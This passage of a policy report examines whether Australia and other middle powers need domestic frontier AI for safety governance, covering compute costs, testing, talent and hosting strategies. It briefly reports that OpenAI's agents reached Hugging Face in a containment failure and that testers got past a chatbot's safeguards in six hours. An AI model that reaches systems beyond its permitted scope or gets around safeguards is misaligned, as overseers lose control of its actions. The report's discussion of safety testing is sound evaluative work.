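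The disclosure also weakens the case for using compute as a legal threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss some capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the advice more credible. Australia should probably not rely on 10^26 alone in its planned law.

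International agreements face the same difficulty. Several proposals for slowing AI development would have inspectors monitor large data centres, but backslashN fears that dangerous models will soon need too little compute for such monitoring to work. Nesov thinks whether monitoring can work depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require.

### Why catching up is cheap and keeping pace is not

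The price of using a model of a given ability is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

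The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to less than fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors match it. AI companies may also be selling below full cost, so prices are not a reliable measure of it.

These figures measure the cost of running models, not of training them. The cost of training a model to a given level of performance is also falling quickly, but more slowly than the cost of running one. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the compute needed about every eight months, and that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026.

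Suppose Australia spent US$200 million on a training run that matched today's leading models. With better methods, anyone could reach the same level for about US$70 million a year later, and for US$25 million the year after that. But the leaders would have moved ahead by then, because they use the same methods and spend more each year. The cost of a leading model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. To keep up, Australia would have to spend US$200 million in the first year, US$700 million in the second and about US$2.5 billion in the third. Even if costs multiplied by only 2.4 each year, the rate measured since 2016, the final runs alone would cost more than US$1.8 billion over three years.

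That growth may be slowing. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that its recent runs were smaller than outsiders thought, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect power and capital to limit the largest runs. But Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's total spending on compute is still quadrupling every year. If less of that money goes on final runs, more must go on experiments, later training and serving users, and a rival would have to pay for those as well.

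Followers also save money by copying, as Chinese developers have done. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how they distil American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proven, and hear about promising ideas from published research and gossip. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not do this. An Australian developer could also save a lot of money by copying, but it would learn least when American companies held models back, which is when Australia would most need a model of its own.

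A country also doesn't need to train a model equivalent to last year's best, because it can usually download something similar. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open-weight models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of adapting an open-weight model to a national language or specialist field at less than US$10 million.

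### What testing costs

Testing a model can be cheap. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's NCSC reported in March 2026 that one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65. At that price, testing ten models with ten attempts each would cost £6,500. The money needed to buy the chips for the example training run would cover more than 1.5 million attempts.

The test showed that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on the attack to completing more than half of it. A government that spent a few thousand pounds could therefore have seen the danger growing, at least in hacking.

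Tests have since become longer and more expensive, as the 15-hour runs in Zero Energy show. Even if a harder test cost a hundred times as much, twelve attempts would cost £78,000, less than a small team's annual salaries. Falling AI prices help testers less than they help most users, because testers usually want the newest models, which are the most expensive.

Most of the cost is the months of staff time needed to prepare and analyse a test like Zero Energy. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national capacity for independent testing, including training the people to do it, would cost tens of millions of US dollars a year. Skilled people may be harder to find than the money. But a country would not need to own a cluster that could train a frontier model.

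### Which safety research needs large compute

Research on finished models, such as probing safeguards, measuring dangerous abilities and reconstructing incidents from logs, generally needs little compute. So does research on containment, or preventing a model from reaching systems it should not touch. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the July incident in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face was mainly a failure of containment, a discipline that any organisation can practise on its own machines.

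Studying a large model's internal workings takes more computing power, because the chips have to hold all its weights in memory. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they would fill 35 H100s, so a laboratory would need at least five standard eight-chip servers. At US$30,000 to US$50,000 a chip, the 40 chips would cost US$1.2 million to US$2 million. Retraining such a model, for instance to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, takes even more memory, but renting 500 chips for a week would cost only US$170,000 to US$340,000 at the prices above.

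The cost rises sharply when researchers want to know how a fault develops during training, because they have to train many models that differ in a single respect and compare the results. Ten runs of 10^24 operations each, a hundredth of the size of the example, would cost US$14 million to US$28 million. A large public computer could handle these runs, but researchers still wouldn't know whether the findings hold for models a hundred times larger, which only a frontier developer can easily check.

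Researchers can save money by starting from a published model and studying only the later stages of training, which greatly affect a model's ability. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. The difference came from reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for doing tasks well. Kaplan warns that heavier reliance on this stage could create safety risks of its own, so reinforcement learning is a good subject for a public laboratory that can't afford pretraining.

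Developers' own safety teams have far more compute than most outsiders. Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its research compute for safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic called the figure conservative because it excludes work that advanced safety and capability equally. The company spends nearly US$10 billion a quarter. If only a tenth of that went on research, 6 per cent of the research spending would be about US$60 million, more than many governments would spend on testing in a year.

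### Public compute programmes

Governments have started buying compute for universities, start-ups and public bodies, but in quantities suited to research. The table compares some purchases and machines from before 2026 with the example run of 10^26 operations. The comparison assumes that all the chips could work together on that run alone, which no government would allow for long.

| Country | Public money | Chips | Time for the example run |
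|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$2 billion over five years, announced in 2024 | No overall number set | — |
| Britain | £225 million for Isambard-AI, opened in 2025 | 5,448 | About 530 days |
| South Korea | 1.46 trillion won in 2025 | About 13,000 | 220 days or less |
| Japan | ¥72.5 billion in subsidies to five cloud companies in 2024 | 6,128 in a separate public machine, ABCI 3.0 | About 470 days |
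| Australia | A$70 million for Gadi, opened in 2019 | 640, of an older type | About a century |

Canada's strategy combines public supercomputers, help for smaller companies to buy computing time, and support for private data centres. Canada promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, the Canadian developer, but the money would help fill a data centre run by an American company, CoreWeave. Britain wants to expand its public AI computing twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, and has given AISI priority access to its research machines.

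South Korea has gone furthest. In October 2025 Nvidia said the country's government and companies would install more than 260,000 of its chips, including up to 50,000 for public projects. That many H100s could finish the example run in about two months. Japan has relied more on subsidising private suppliers, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe its aim as a selective fallback rather than independence.

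Australia's two main public supercomputers, Gadi in Canberra and Setonix in Perth, mostly serve fields such as climate science and astronomy. Their age and purpose explain the extreme figure in the table better than any Australian judgement about AI does. Still, Australian safety researchers who want to compare training methods on mid-sized models have no public machine like Isambard-AI, which could run the ten-run experiment above in under two months.

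The largest public plans are still much smaller than private ones. The EU hopes to seed four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, while a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 550,000, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity.

### Who controls Australia's data centres

Australia has far more computing power in private data centres than in public ones, but several parties control the private centres. Investors led by the American firm Blackstone agreed in 2024 to buy AirTrunk, one of the largest operators, for A$24 billion. NextDC trades on the Australian stock exchange, and CDC, which hosts many government systems, belongs mainly to New Zealand's Infratil and Australian public investment funds. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run their own centres.

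The owner of a data centre controls physical access, power and cooling, but the tenant usually owns the chips and decides who may use them. An Australian-owned centre can therefore be full of chips that no Australian controls. An American tenant also has to obey American law.

Australia's government has some power over all the private data centres in the country. It can block foreign investment or attach conditions to it, and under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 it can give operators directions during a serious cyber attack. State governments control planning approval. None of these powers lets a minister assign chips to a university or a safety institute. Private data centres serve as a national research resource only if a contract or a condition of approval reserves part of their capacity, as the parliamentary committee recommended in November. The government also hopes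 to host foreign companies' training runs in return for access, but this arrangement would not by itself give Australian researchers computing time.

### American control of chip supply

The chips in a data centre usually come from American companies, whoever owns it, and the US government decides which countries may buy them. It began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and later extended the restrictions to countries from which it thought chips might reach China.

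In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, would have had preferential access. Countries under American arms embargoes would have got almost nothing, and the rest, including Singapore, would have faced caps on imported computing power. The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that would have exempted most of the Claude models released in 2026.

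Allies in the capped group objected, and the Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Woodward and Rogoyski found no successor in place by August 2026. The export-control law behind the June letter to Anthropic still applies to chips. Australia no longer has a written guarantee of preferential treatment, and the Commerce Department could require a licence for chip exports to Australia in the same way.

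## Talent: whether evaluators must come from a domestic industry

Testing a model takes few chips but many skilled people. The need for expertise is the strongest safety argument for a domestic AI industry. If people could learn to judge frontier models only by building them, a country that built none would never have good evaluators of its own. But knowing how training works is only one of several things evaluators need.

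### Which skills come from developers

Britain's AI Security Institute recruits from many fields. In October 2026 it was advertising for a software engineer in its chemistry and biology team, an engineer to lead work on how AI influences people, and technical staff to control AI agents and investigate what they have done. Writing rules also requires skills in law and administration. The table lists the main skills and where people can most easily learn them.

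| Skill | Used for | Where people can learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into networks and tracing break-ins | Testing, investigation | Security companies, intelligence agencies |
| Judging whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon | Testing | University and government laboratories |
| Designing experiments and analysing results | Testing, standards | Universities |
| Getting round safeguards, running agents and reading their logs | Testing, investigation | Practice on open-weight models |
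| Drafting duties that a regulator can enforce | Rule-writing | Government, law firms |
| Knowing how large training runs go wrong and what records a developer keeps | Investigation, rule-writing | Developers |

Only knowledge of large training runs depends heavily on having worked for a developer. An investigator needs it to decide which files to ask for, and a legislator needs it to judge whether a company could have noticed a fault sooner. People can't learn it from open-weight models, because these are released after training is finished.

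Even AISI may be short of this knowledge. According to The Star, its researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models. But AISI's *About* page says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if companies share only an outline of their methods.

People can do much of the other work without having built a frontier model. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's attacks on safeguards, was 25 in May 2026. After attending Harvard, he chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. His team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This is good evidence against the claim that only builders can judge frontier models, although Davies works alongside people from OpenAI and Google and may have learned from them.

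### Where the institutes' senior staff came from

Most of AISI's early technical leaders had worked for AI developers. Jade Leung left OpenAI in October 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer, taking a big pay cut, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

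Britain valued experience inside AI developers enough to recruit for it, which gives advocates of a domestic industry a fair point. But those developers were American-owned, so Britain gained the experience without controlling the companies. Leung's career is also weaker evidence than it looks, because she led OpenAI's governance team rather than training models. Some of Britain's candidates already lived in London, an advantage the Australian government would lack because it would have to persuade most such people to move.

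Other institutes have relied less on developers. Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's, worked in IBM Japan's research and software laboratories and then for the insurer Sompo Japan, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). A comparison by Japan's Cabinet Office counts 31 staff, some of whom also hold posts at public research bodies, and describes the institute's resources as overwhelmingly smaller than those of its British and American counterparts. Yet Japan has led joint testing in the international network. *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* (da Mota, 2024) explains that Canada's institute funds university research and also works through the National Research Council, a government laboratory. Singapore put its institute inside Nanyang Technological University. Comparable figures for its budget and staff are hard to find.

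A country can start testing with people from universities and ordinary technology companies, as these institutes did. But their example doesn't establish that such people can match AISI, which has published far more about the most dangerous abilities of frontier models.

Australia's institute has A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million in its first financial year, according to Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*.

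| Institute | Budget | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66 million a year | Over 200 in September 2025, about 90 of them specialists | AI Security Institute; Cabinet Office of Japan |
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | Still recruiting in 2026 | Dudley-Nicholson |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years, from 2024 | Uses university and government researchers | Dudley-Nicholson; da Mota |
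| Japan | ¥380 million in a supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 | 31, including shared staff | Cabinet Office of Japan |
| United States | About US$10 million a year | — | Associated Press |

The Star gives AISI only about 100 employees, probably because it counted technical staff alone. AISI itself reports more than 100 of those.

Several of these bodies are growing. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI but didn't say over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Canada's June 2026 strategy included C$50 million for its institute (BetaKit, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*), though it isn't clear whether this is on top of the 2024 money. In December the Canadian government gave the institute C$2 million more for cyber security research (Global News, *AI minister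 says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). Japan planned in late 2025 to double its institute's staff immediately, and its prime minister has since spoken of reaching about 200 (JD Supra, *Post Election Japan*).

A domestic AI industry does not automatically give a government expertise, which the government still has to pay for. The American figure shows this most clearly. The United States hosts more frontier developers than any other country but spends far less than Britain on its testing body, whose head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

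### Where researchers work, and where they move

The investor Anirudh Suri writes in *Digital swing states*, published in Hindustan Times, that the United States and China have nearly 70 per cent of the world's top-tier AI researchers. He doesn't define "top-tier" or explain the count. Researchers usually produce such figures by looking up where people with papers at a leading conference studied and where they work now. That method misses people whose employers publish little, including many who train frontier models.

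If the figure is roughly right, other countries have about 30 per cent of the leading researchers, compared with 18 per cent of AI compute and a tenth of the notable models released in 2025. Middle powers would then be less short of researchers than of other resources. However, many of those researchers work on subjects far from frontier safety and would need retraining.

Evidence on migration is mostly anecdotal. The best-documented case is Canada, where the research institute CIFAR and three national AI institutes warned the government in July 2025 of a "global war for AI talent". Castanet's *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers* reports that holders of CIFAR's publicly funded research chairs had left for xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT. The institutes didn't say how many had left, and they were asking for money at the time.

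The government has since paid C$24 million for 20 new chairs and 22 renewals, which brought the total to 143, according to BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent*. There were 126 when the institutes wrote their letter. If those 20 were the only new appointments, about three holders left or retired, which is a small loss. Even a few departures can matter, though, if the people leaving would have trained everyone else.

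### Australia's shortage

Australia has fewer people to draw on. Its investment in research and development has been falling for more than a decade and is below the OECD average, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia’s interests, we must invest*. Few Australians have experience in AI safety, and foreign technology companies and non-profits already compete for them. Figures on how many AI graduates emigrate would help show how serious the loss is, but they rarely appear in public debate.

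Money is the clearer problem. Australia's institute gets about A$7.5 million a year on average, while Dudley-Nicholson puts AISI's annual budget at A$120 million, 16 times as much. Britain's population is only about two and a half times Australia's. AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000, and at that salary the Australian institute could employ fewer than 30 people even if it spent its whole budget on salaries.

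The government moved quickly at first. A set-up plan released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) scheduled technical staff to start in December 2025, a month after ministers announced the institute. The department's choice to lead it was Kate Conroy, a philosopher who had worked on AI policy for the Queensland government and kept a post as head of responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute* (2026).

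Some campaigners had wanted a different kind of leader. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland said the institute needed someone "with credibility in Silicon Valley" who could negotiate with companies for access (EIN Presswire, *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement*, 2025). Conroy's background looks better suited to writing rules than to negotiating access. But AISI did well under Beaumont, who came from an intelligence agency, so the technical staff probably matter more than the director's career.

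Those staff will soon have more to do, because the government wants the institute to carry out the independent assessments that its planned law will require. Information Age reported that when ministers announced this in November 2026, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked, "Where are those people in the plan?"

### Substitutes for a home industry

Recruiting abroad is the fastest way to get experienced people. The UK's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsors their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Australian government jobs normally go to citizens, but agency heads can make exceptions, and using that power freely would cost almost nothing. Security vetting limits what foreign recruits can do. The middle levels of British clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest level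 usually requires ten. A new arrival could test safeguards immediately but might have to wait years to see secret intelligence about attackers.

Exchanges cost less but build up a staff more slowly. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two countries' agreement of May 2026 will "open the door to staff exchanges", but that wording commits neither side to sending anyone. Exchanges also take people away from small institutes that can barely spare them. They work best for skills that people can teach their colleagues when they return.

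Fellowships and research chairs keep people in a country's universities, where a government can consult them and they can train students. Canada's C$24 million comes to about C$570,000 for each chair created or renewed. Suri also proposes joint doctoral programmes between middle powers. These measures give researchers experience of a frontier training run only if a developer takes part.

Foreign developers' local offices can provide that experience if they do research. Google DeepMind's London headquarters is the best example. Staff don't learn how to train a model at an office that only sells subscriptions. A local data centre doesn't provide the experience either, because engineers can direct a training run there from San Francisco. If the Australian government wants expertise from the companies it hopes to host, it should ask them to place research jobs in Australia and lend some of those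 researchers to the institute.

Independent research groups may be the closest substitute for a domestic developer. METR trains no frontier models, yet Anthropic has let it study internal records and the EU has hired it for advice. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) reports that Canada is investing C$150 million and Germany €100 million in LawZero, a Montréal organisation that works on safer AI systems. Canada's share is three times what it promised its safety institute in 2024. Such a group can give researchers large projects of their own, although government still has to persuade some of them to share what they learn.

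### Whether trained people stay

A country that trains evaluators at public expense may lose them to the companies that build frontier models, where they can earn far more. If the country has no developer of its own, they may have to emigrate to take those jobs. Woodward and Rogoyski include control over where talented people work among the things that countries with little AI capability cannot achieve. On this view, a national developer is worth having even if its models are mediocre, because it keeps skilled people where the government can call on them.

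Canada's experience doesn't support that hope very well. It had Cohere when the research chairs left, and two of the three destinations in the institutes' letter were universities, so a shortage of Canadian AI companies can't fully explain the departures. A small developer also can't match the leaders' pay. As early as 2023, world-leading researchers could earn several million dollars a year, according to the TIME article *Ian Hogarth*.

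AISI has recruited people despite this by offering interesting work and a chance to serve the public. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some call a government "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to leave. Leung gave up her full-time post in September 2026 for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's careers page now lists Irving as a former chief scientist. Several employees have gone on sick leave with stress, partly because of the tight schedule for testing unreleased models, according to a summary of a Financial Times report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A larger staff might ease that schedule, but a domestic developer would not.

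People who move between companies and government also bring conflicts of interest. Hogarth, who chairs AISI, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining, and in September 2026 Byrne asked ministers whether they would review the rules on moves between senior public posts and large technology companies. A national developer would add to the problem, since an evaluator might later want a job at the company whose models the institute judges.

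A domestic developer could also hire people the government needs. Canada's equity investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere is meant to support at least 1,000 well-paid technical jobs by 2030, roughly ten times the number of technical staff at AISI. Most of those jobs will not be for safety evaluators, and there is no evidence yet that Cohere has drawn people away from the Canadian institute. But in a country with only a few dozen suitable people, a new company that hired twenty of them could leave the government with too few.

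A developer might increase the supply of evaluators by attracting expatriates home and training graduates who later join the government, but a well-funded institute could do the same. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* argues that spending up to A$100 million a year would make Australia a leader in the AI safety industry. That is optimistic about the business prospects, but the spending would at least create local jobs in the skill the government is short of.

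The Australian government plans to bring its testing law to parliament in 2027. An AI developer founded in Australia now would therefore compete with the institute for staff just as the institute's workload grew, and the people it trained would become available only years later.

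## Strategies between self-sufficiency and dependence

A country has several options between founding a frontier developer and simply buying what American companies sell. Chatham House groups them into four. A middle power can specialise in something the AI industry needs, align itself with one superpower, share costs and bargaining power with other countries, or hedge by combining several suppliers with a few capabilities of its own. Australia's government prefers a fifth, hosting American companies' training runs. All five are mainly ways to secure AI for economic or military use, so a strategy can achieve that and still do little for safety governance.

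### Hosting foreign training runs

In Open Forum's *In search of sovereign AI capability*, David Wroe, a fellow at the defence think tank ASPI, argues for hosting. He expects that as models become more powerful, the United States will find it harder to share them, even with trusted allies. If American companies trained those models in Australia, he argues, the country would gain serious leverage. He compares this to Pine Gap, the joint base near Alice Springs that gives Australia access to intelligence collected with American technology.

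Wroe wants the Foreign Investment Review Board to approve foreign-funded data centres only if Australians get reasonable access to the models trained there. Further conditions could reserve computing power for Australian researchers. If relations with Washington got much worse, Australia could then train its own models for national security and critical infrastructure, perhaps with other democracies.

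Leicht has proposed similar deals for middle powers in general. He wants governments to sign them with AI companies rather than Washington, and to demand that any model on sale in the United States also be on sale in their country. A company with billions of dollars invested abroad would then have a reason to lobby against another withdrawal. Forethought, a research organisation, adds that foreign data centres would strengthen the companies' position in disputes with the US government.

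The main weakness of hosting is legal. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) points out that a government that can give orders to a developer also controls its models in other countries. A contract with Australia would not entitle Anthropic to ignore an American order. Lobbying might shorten a withdrawal, but even the 18-day withdrawal in June could have done serious harm if it had coincided with a cyber attack.

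The comparison with Pine Gap also overstates the leverage Australia would gain from hosting a data centre. Two governments run the base together under a formal agreement, Australians work inside it, and its satellites need a ground station in that part of the world. A data centre has a single operator and can go almost anywhere with enough power. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to spend $10 billion over six years on computing power from a centre in Norway, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power*. Once training ends, the company can copy the weights to another country and no longer needs the Australian site for that model. Australia's leverage is therefore greatest before construction starts.

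The comparison would fit better if Australian evaluators worked on the training runs. They could test partly trained models, read incident records and learn how large runs go wrong, which is the hardest knowledge to get for a country without developers. The parliamentary committee's proposal to put evaluators inside the laboratories could allow this, though Wroe doesn't ask for it. According to Piper Alderman, the committee also wants licences for large data centres but hasn't settled who would need one or who would issue it. A licence would suit these conditions better than a single investment approval, because the government could threaten to withdraw it years later.

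Some critics reject the whole strategy. Michael Shoebridge, a former deputy director of the Australian Signals Directorate, argues that training American-owned models in local data centres would give Australia neither ownership nor control, and that its agencies can already buy access. The recording industry commissioned his report, according to HeadTopics' *Defence Report Accuses Big Tech of Using National Security*, but he is right that Australia would not own the models. The directorate's current head, Abigail Bradshaw, told a parliamentary inquiry that local training would bring significant security benefits. In Europe, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) argues that tying European industry to American laboratories would only deepen its dependence on them.

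Hosting costs the public little because the companies pay for the buildings and chips. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) explains that the Australian government wants large data centres to put as much power into the grid as they use. But Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises the risk that a frontier data centre could become a target for adversaries. The companies also want Australia to change its copyright law.

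### The copyright dispute

Training a model involves copying the works in its training data, and a country's copyright law generally covers copying within its borders. Developers in the United States rely on a broad exemption for "fair use", which Australian law doesn't have. They can train a model there and sell it to Australians, so strict Australian rules may do more to move training abroad than to get creators paid. Legal 500's *Australia's AI Copyright Challenges* (2026) warns of this risk.

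Australia's Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a copyright exemption for AI training in October 2025. By July 2026, AI companies were offering billions of dollars' worth of data centres in return for one, and the governing Labor Party was divided (Stanciuc, *Australia AI copyright fight*, 2026). Anthropic linked a $21.6 billion investment to certainty about copyright (Australasian Lawyer, *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty*, 2026). OpenAI said it couldn't build a training centre in Australia under current law.

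In September Rowland's department showed groups of rights holders two options, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). Both would let companies train AI on online material unless the owner opted out. Under the first, companies would pay a central body or make deals with royalty-collecting groups. Under the second, they would need to make only a set number of deals, and creators outside those deals would get nothing. Dean Ormston, who runs a music licensing body, said that investment conditional on rewriting the law "is not investment". Britain had dropped a similar plan in March after a campaign by musicians. In mid-November the Australian government still officially rejected an exemption and was consulting on paid licensing.

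Wroe suggests a compromise in which AI companies make deals with large media groups and pay into a fund for everyone else. This might work, because Anthropic says it can't negotiate with countless small rights holders one by one. A fund would give companies a known cost and creators some income.

For safety governance, the order of the bargaining matters more than the details of the fund. The companies have publicly offered investment in return for a change in the law. Investment alone gives Australia no right to use or test the models, and if parliament changes the law first, the government will have less to offer in exchange for those rights.

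### Controlling something that developers need

A country can also gain leverage by supplying something that AI developers can't easily get elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. Chatham House advises governments to look for such niches among their existing industries, concentrate investment on one or two, block foreign takeovers, and trade what they supply for long-term access to models. The niche doesn't have to be in chips. Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* recommends finding any sector needed to turn AI progress into real-world effects. For instance, if AI designs a new drug, somebody still has to test and manufacture it.

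Leverage of this kind is hard to use. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay on whether middle powers should build their own models, argues that it works only for a country that can endure American retaliation, which might extend to trade or defence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the United States also claims authority over some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. Brookings would prefer countries to treat mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides, and not to present their supplies as weapons.

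The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models made no exception for the Netherlands or Taiwan. The two countries' leverage didn't deter Washington from acting, but neither had time to respond, so the episode doesn't show that their leverage is useless.

A chip supplier gains no expertise in AI safety, because knowing how to build a lithography machine doesn't help anyone test a model. But its government could demand that developers accept shared testing standards or admit outside evaluators. It could even try to slow AI development, a possibility Leicht raises in *The Awareness Gap*. Any slowdown would take time to appear, since developers would keep the chips they already had.

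Australia has nothing like ASML, and a position like TSMC's takes decades to build. Australia mines a lot of lithium, but China does most of the refining. Its land and energy are valuable to developers, but Canada and Norway can offer those too.

### Aligning with one superpower

Alignment means committing to American or Chinese technology in return for better terms. The United Arab Emirates is the usual example. In late 2023 the United States effectively barred shipments of Nvidia's best chips to the country because of its links with Chinese companies. According to ECFR's *Trump’s AI thaw*, the Emirati company G42 then sold sensitive holdings connected to China, received US$1.5 billion from Microsoft and agreed to build a one-gigawatt data centre complex with OpenAI. The Trump administration later let the Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips a year.

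The United Arab Emirates therefore got the hardware it wanted. Alignment with the United States is less certain to secure access to models, because Australia, a much closer ally, lost access in June along with everyone else. US policy in the Gulf has also changed quickly. Chatham House accepts that alignment is a bet on one superpower staying willing and able to provide access, and recommends that countries get written guarantees and employ enough technical staff to evaluate foreign systems.

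Alignment might also restrict a country's cooperation with others. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would bar signatories from belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The letter's immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but Brookings notes that the draft never mentions China, so its wording could also cover a project among middle powers. Reuters couldn't establish whether the State Department would send it.

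If a country aligns itself with the United States, its testers can learn a lot from American colleagues, and its cyber defenders will probably be among the first foreigners to get new models. But alignment gives its government little leverage over rules and standards, because the country has given up most of its ability to switch to other suppliers.

### Keeping a modest national model

*Against Comparative Advantage* sets out the best case for building national models below the frontier, although its author served on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a "BritGPT" would waste public money. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against making steel, because the country had no iron ore and neighbouring Japan had the world's most efficient producer. South Korea went ahead, and by 1981 the Bank was describing the Korean steelmaker POSCO as the most efficient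 in the world. Countries can therefore create an advantage that they didn't start with.

On this plan, the state and large domestic companies would fund a national laboratory that tried to improve on the best open-weight models rather than match the American leaders. Its model would still be available if the country lost access to foreign ones. Having a decent alternative would also let the country refuse bad terms when negotiating with foreign suppliers.

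POSCO's success in steel is encouraging but would be hard to repeat in AI. The company could buy proven technology from Japan, and steel made by last year's methods still sells. In AI, leading developers keep their best methods secret, and customers abandon models within months.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, rejects building national models that aim to stay a few months behind the leaders. If the United States restricts access to the best models, he argues, followers will be unable to observe or copy them, and the best models will matter too much for second-best ones to be useful. If it doesn't, importing them is cheaper than building a national model.

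This dilemma leaves out the short withdrawals and delays that have already occurred. A second-best model could be useful during those, and Leicht accepts that followers slightly weaken American leverage and let users adapt a model with private data. But a stored open-weight model offers most of these benefits. The case for a national model therefore becomes much stronger if companies stop publishing good open-weight models. *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that Alibaba had already kept its two latest Qwen models closed.

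Adapting an existing model can cost less than US$10 million, while training a large one can cost hundreds of millions. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips to build models for robots and factories, so it still depends on American hardware, according to Brookings. A national laboratory would teach some people how training works and give cyber defenders a fallback, but it would not give testers access to foreign models and would give negotiators very little to trade. Britain may soon provide evidence of how much people learn about training this way. A group of British companies is building an open-weight model on the public Isambard-AI computer, for release in late 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If AISI learns much from it, other governments will have a reason to copy the arrangement.

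### Building a frontier model together

A group of countries could afford far more than any one of them alone. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries gain most by sharing that cost. Each could then run the finished model on its own machines and keep control of sensitive uses. The article cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

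The article also says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who emigrated to California years ago, whom a joint project might recruit but would not have at the start.

In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June order, Leicht tries to work out what such a project would really take. His argument for it runs as follows:

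1. The best models will be so much more powerful than the rest that countries without one will be at the mercy of those who control them.
2. The US government is too volatile for its allies to rely on.
3. The methods that American developers use now are the only proven way to reach the frontier.
4. So a country that wants real independence must build a frontier model by those methods, whatever it costs.

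Leicht considers the logic sound but doubts the premises. Cheaper models may be good enough, allies may negotiate reliable access, and a new technical approach may let others catch up. He also thinks evidence for the worst case is accumulating. The essay's case for building is therefore conditional, and people who cite it as a plain recommendation to build omit the conditions.

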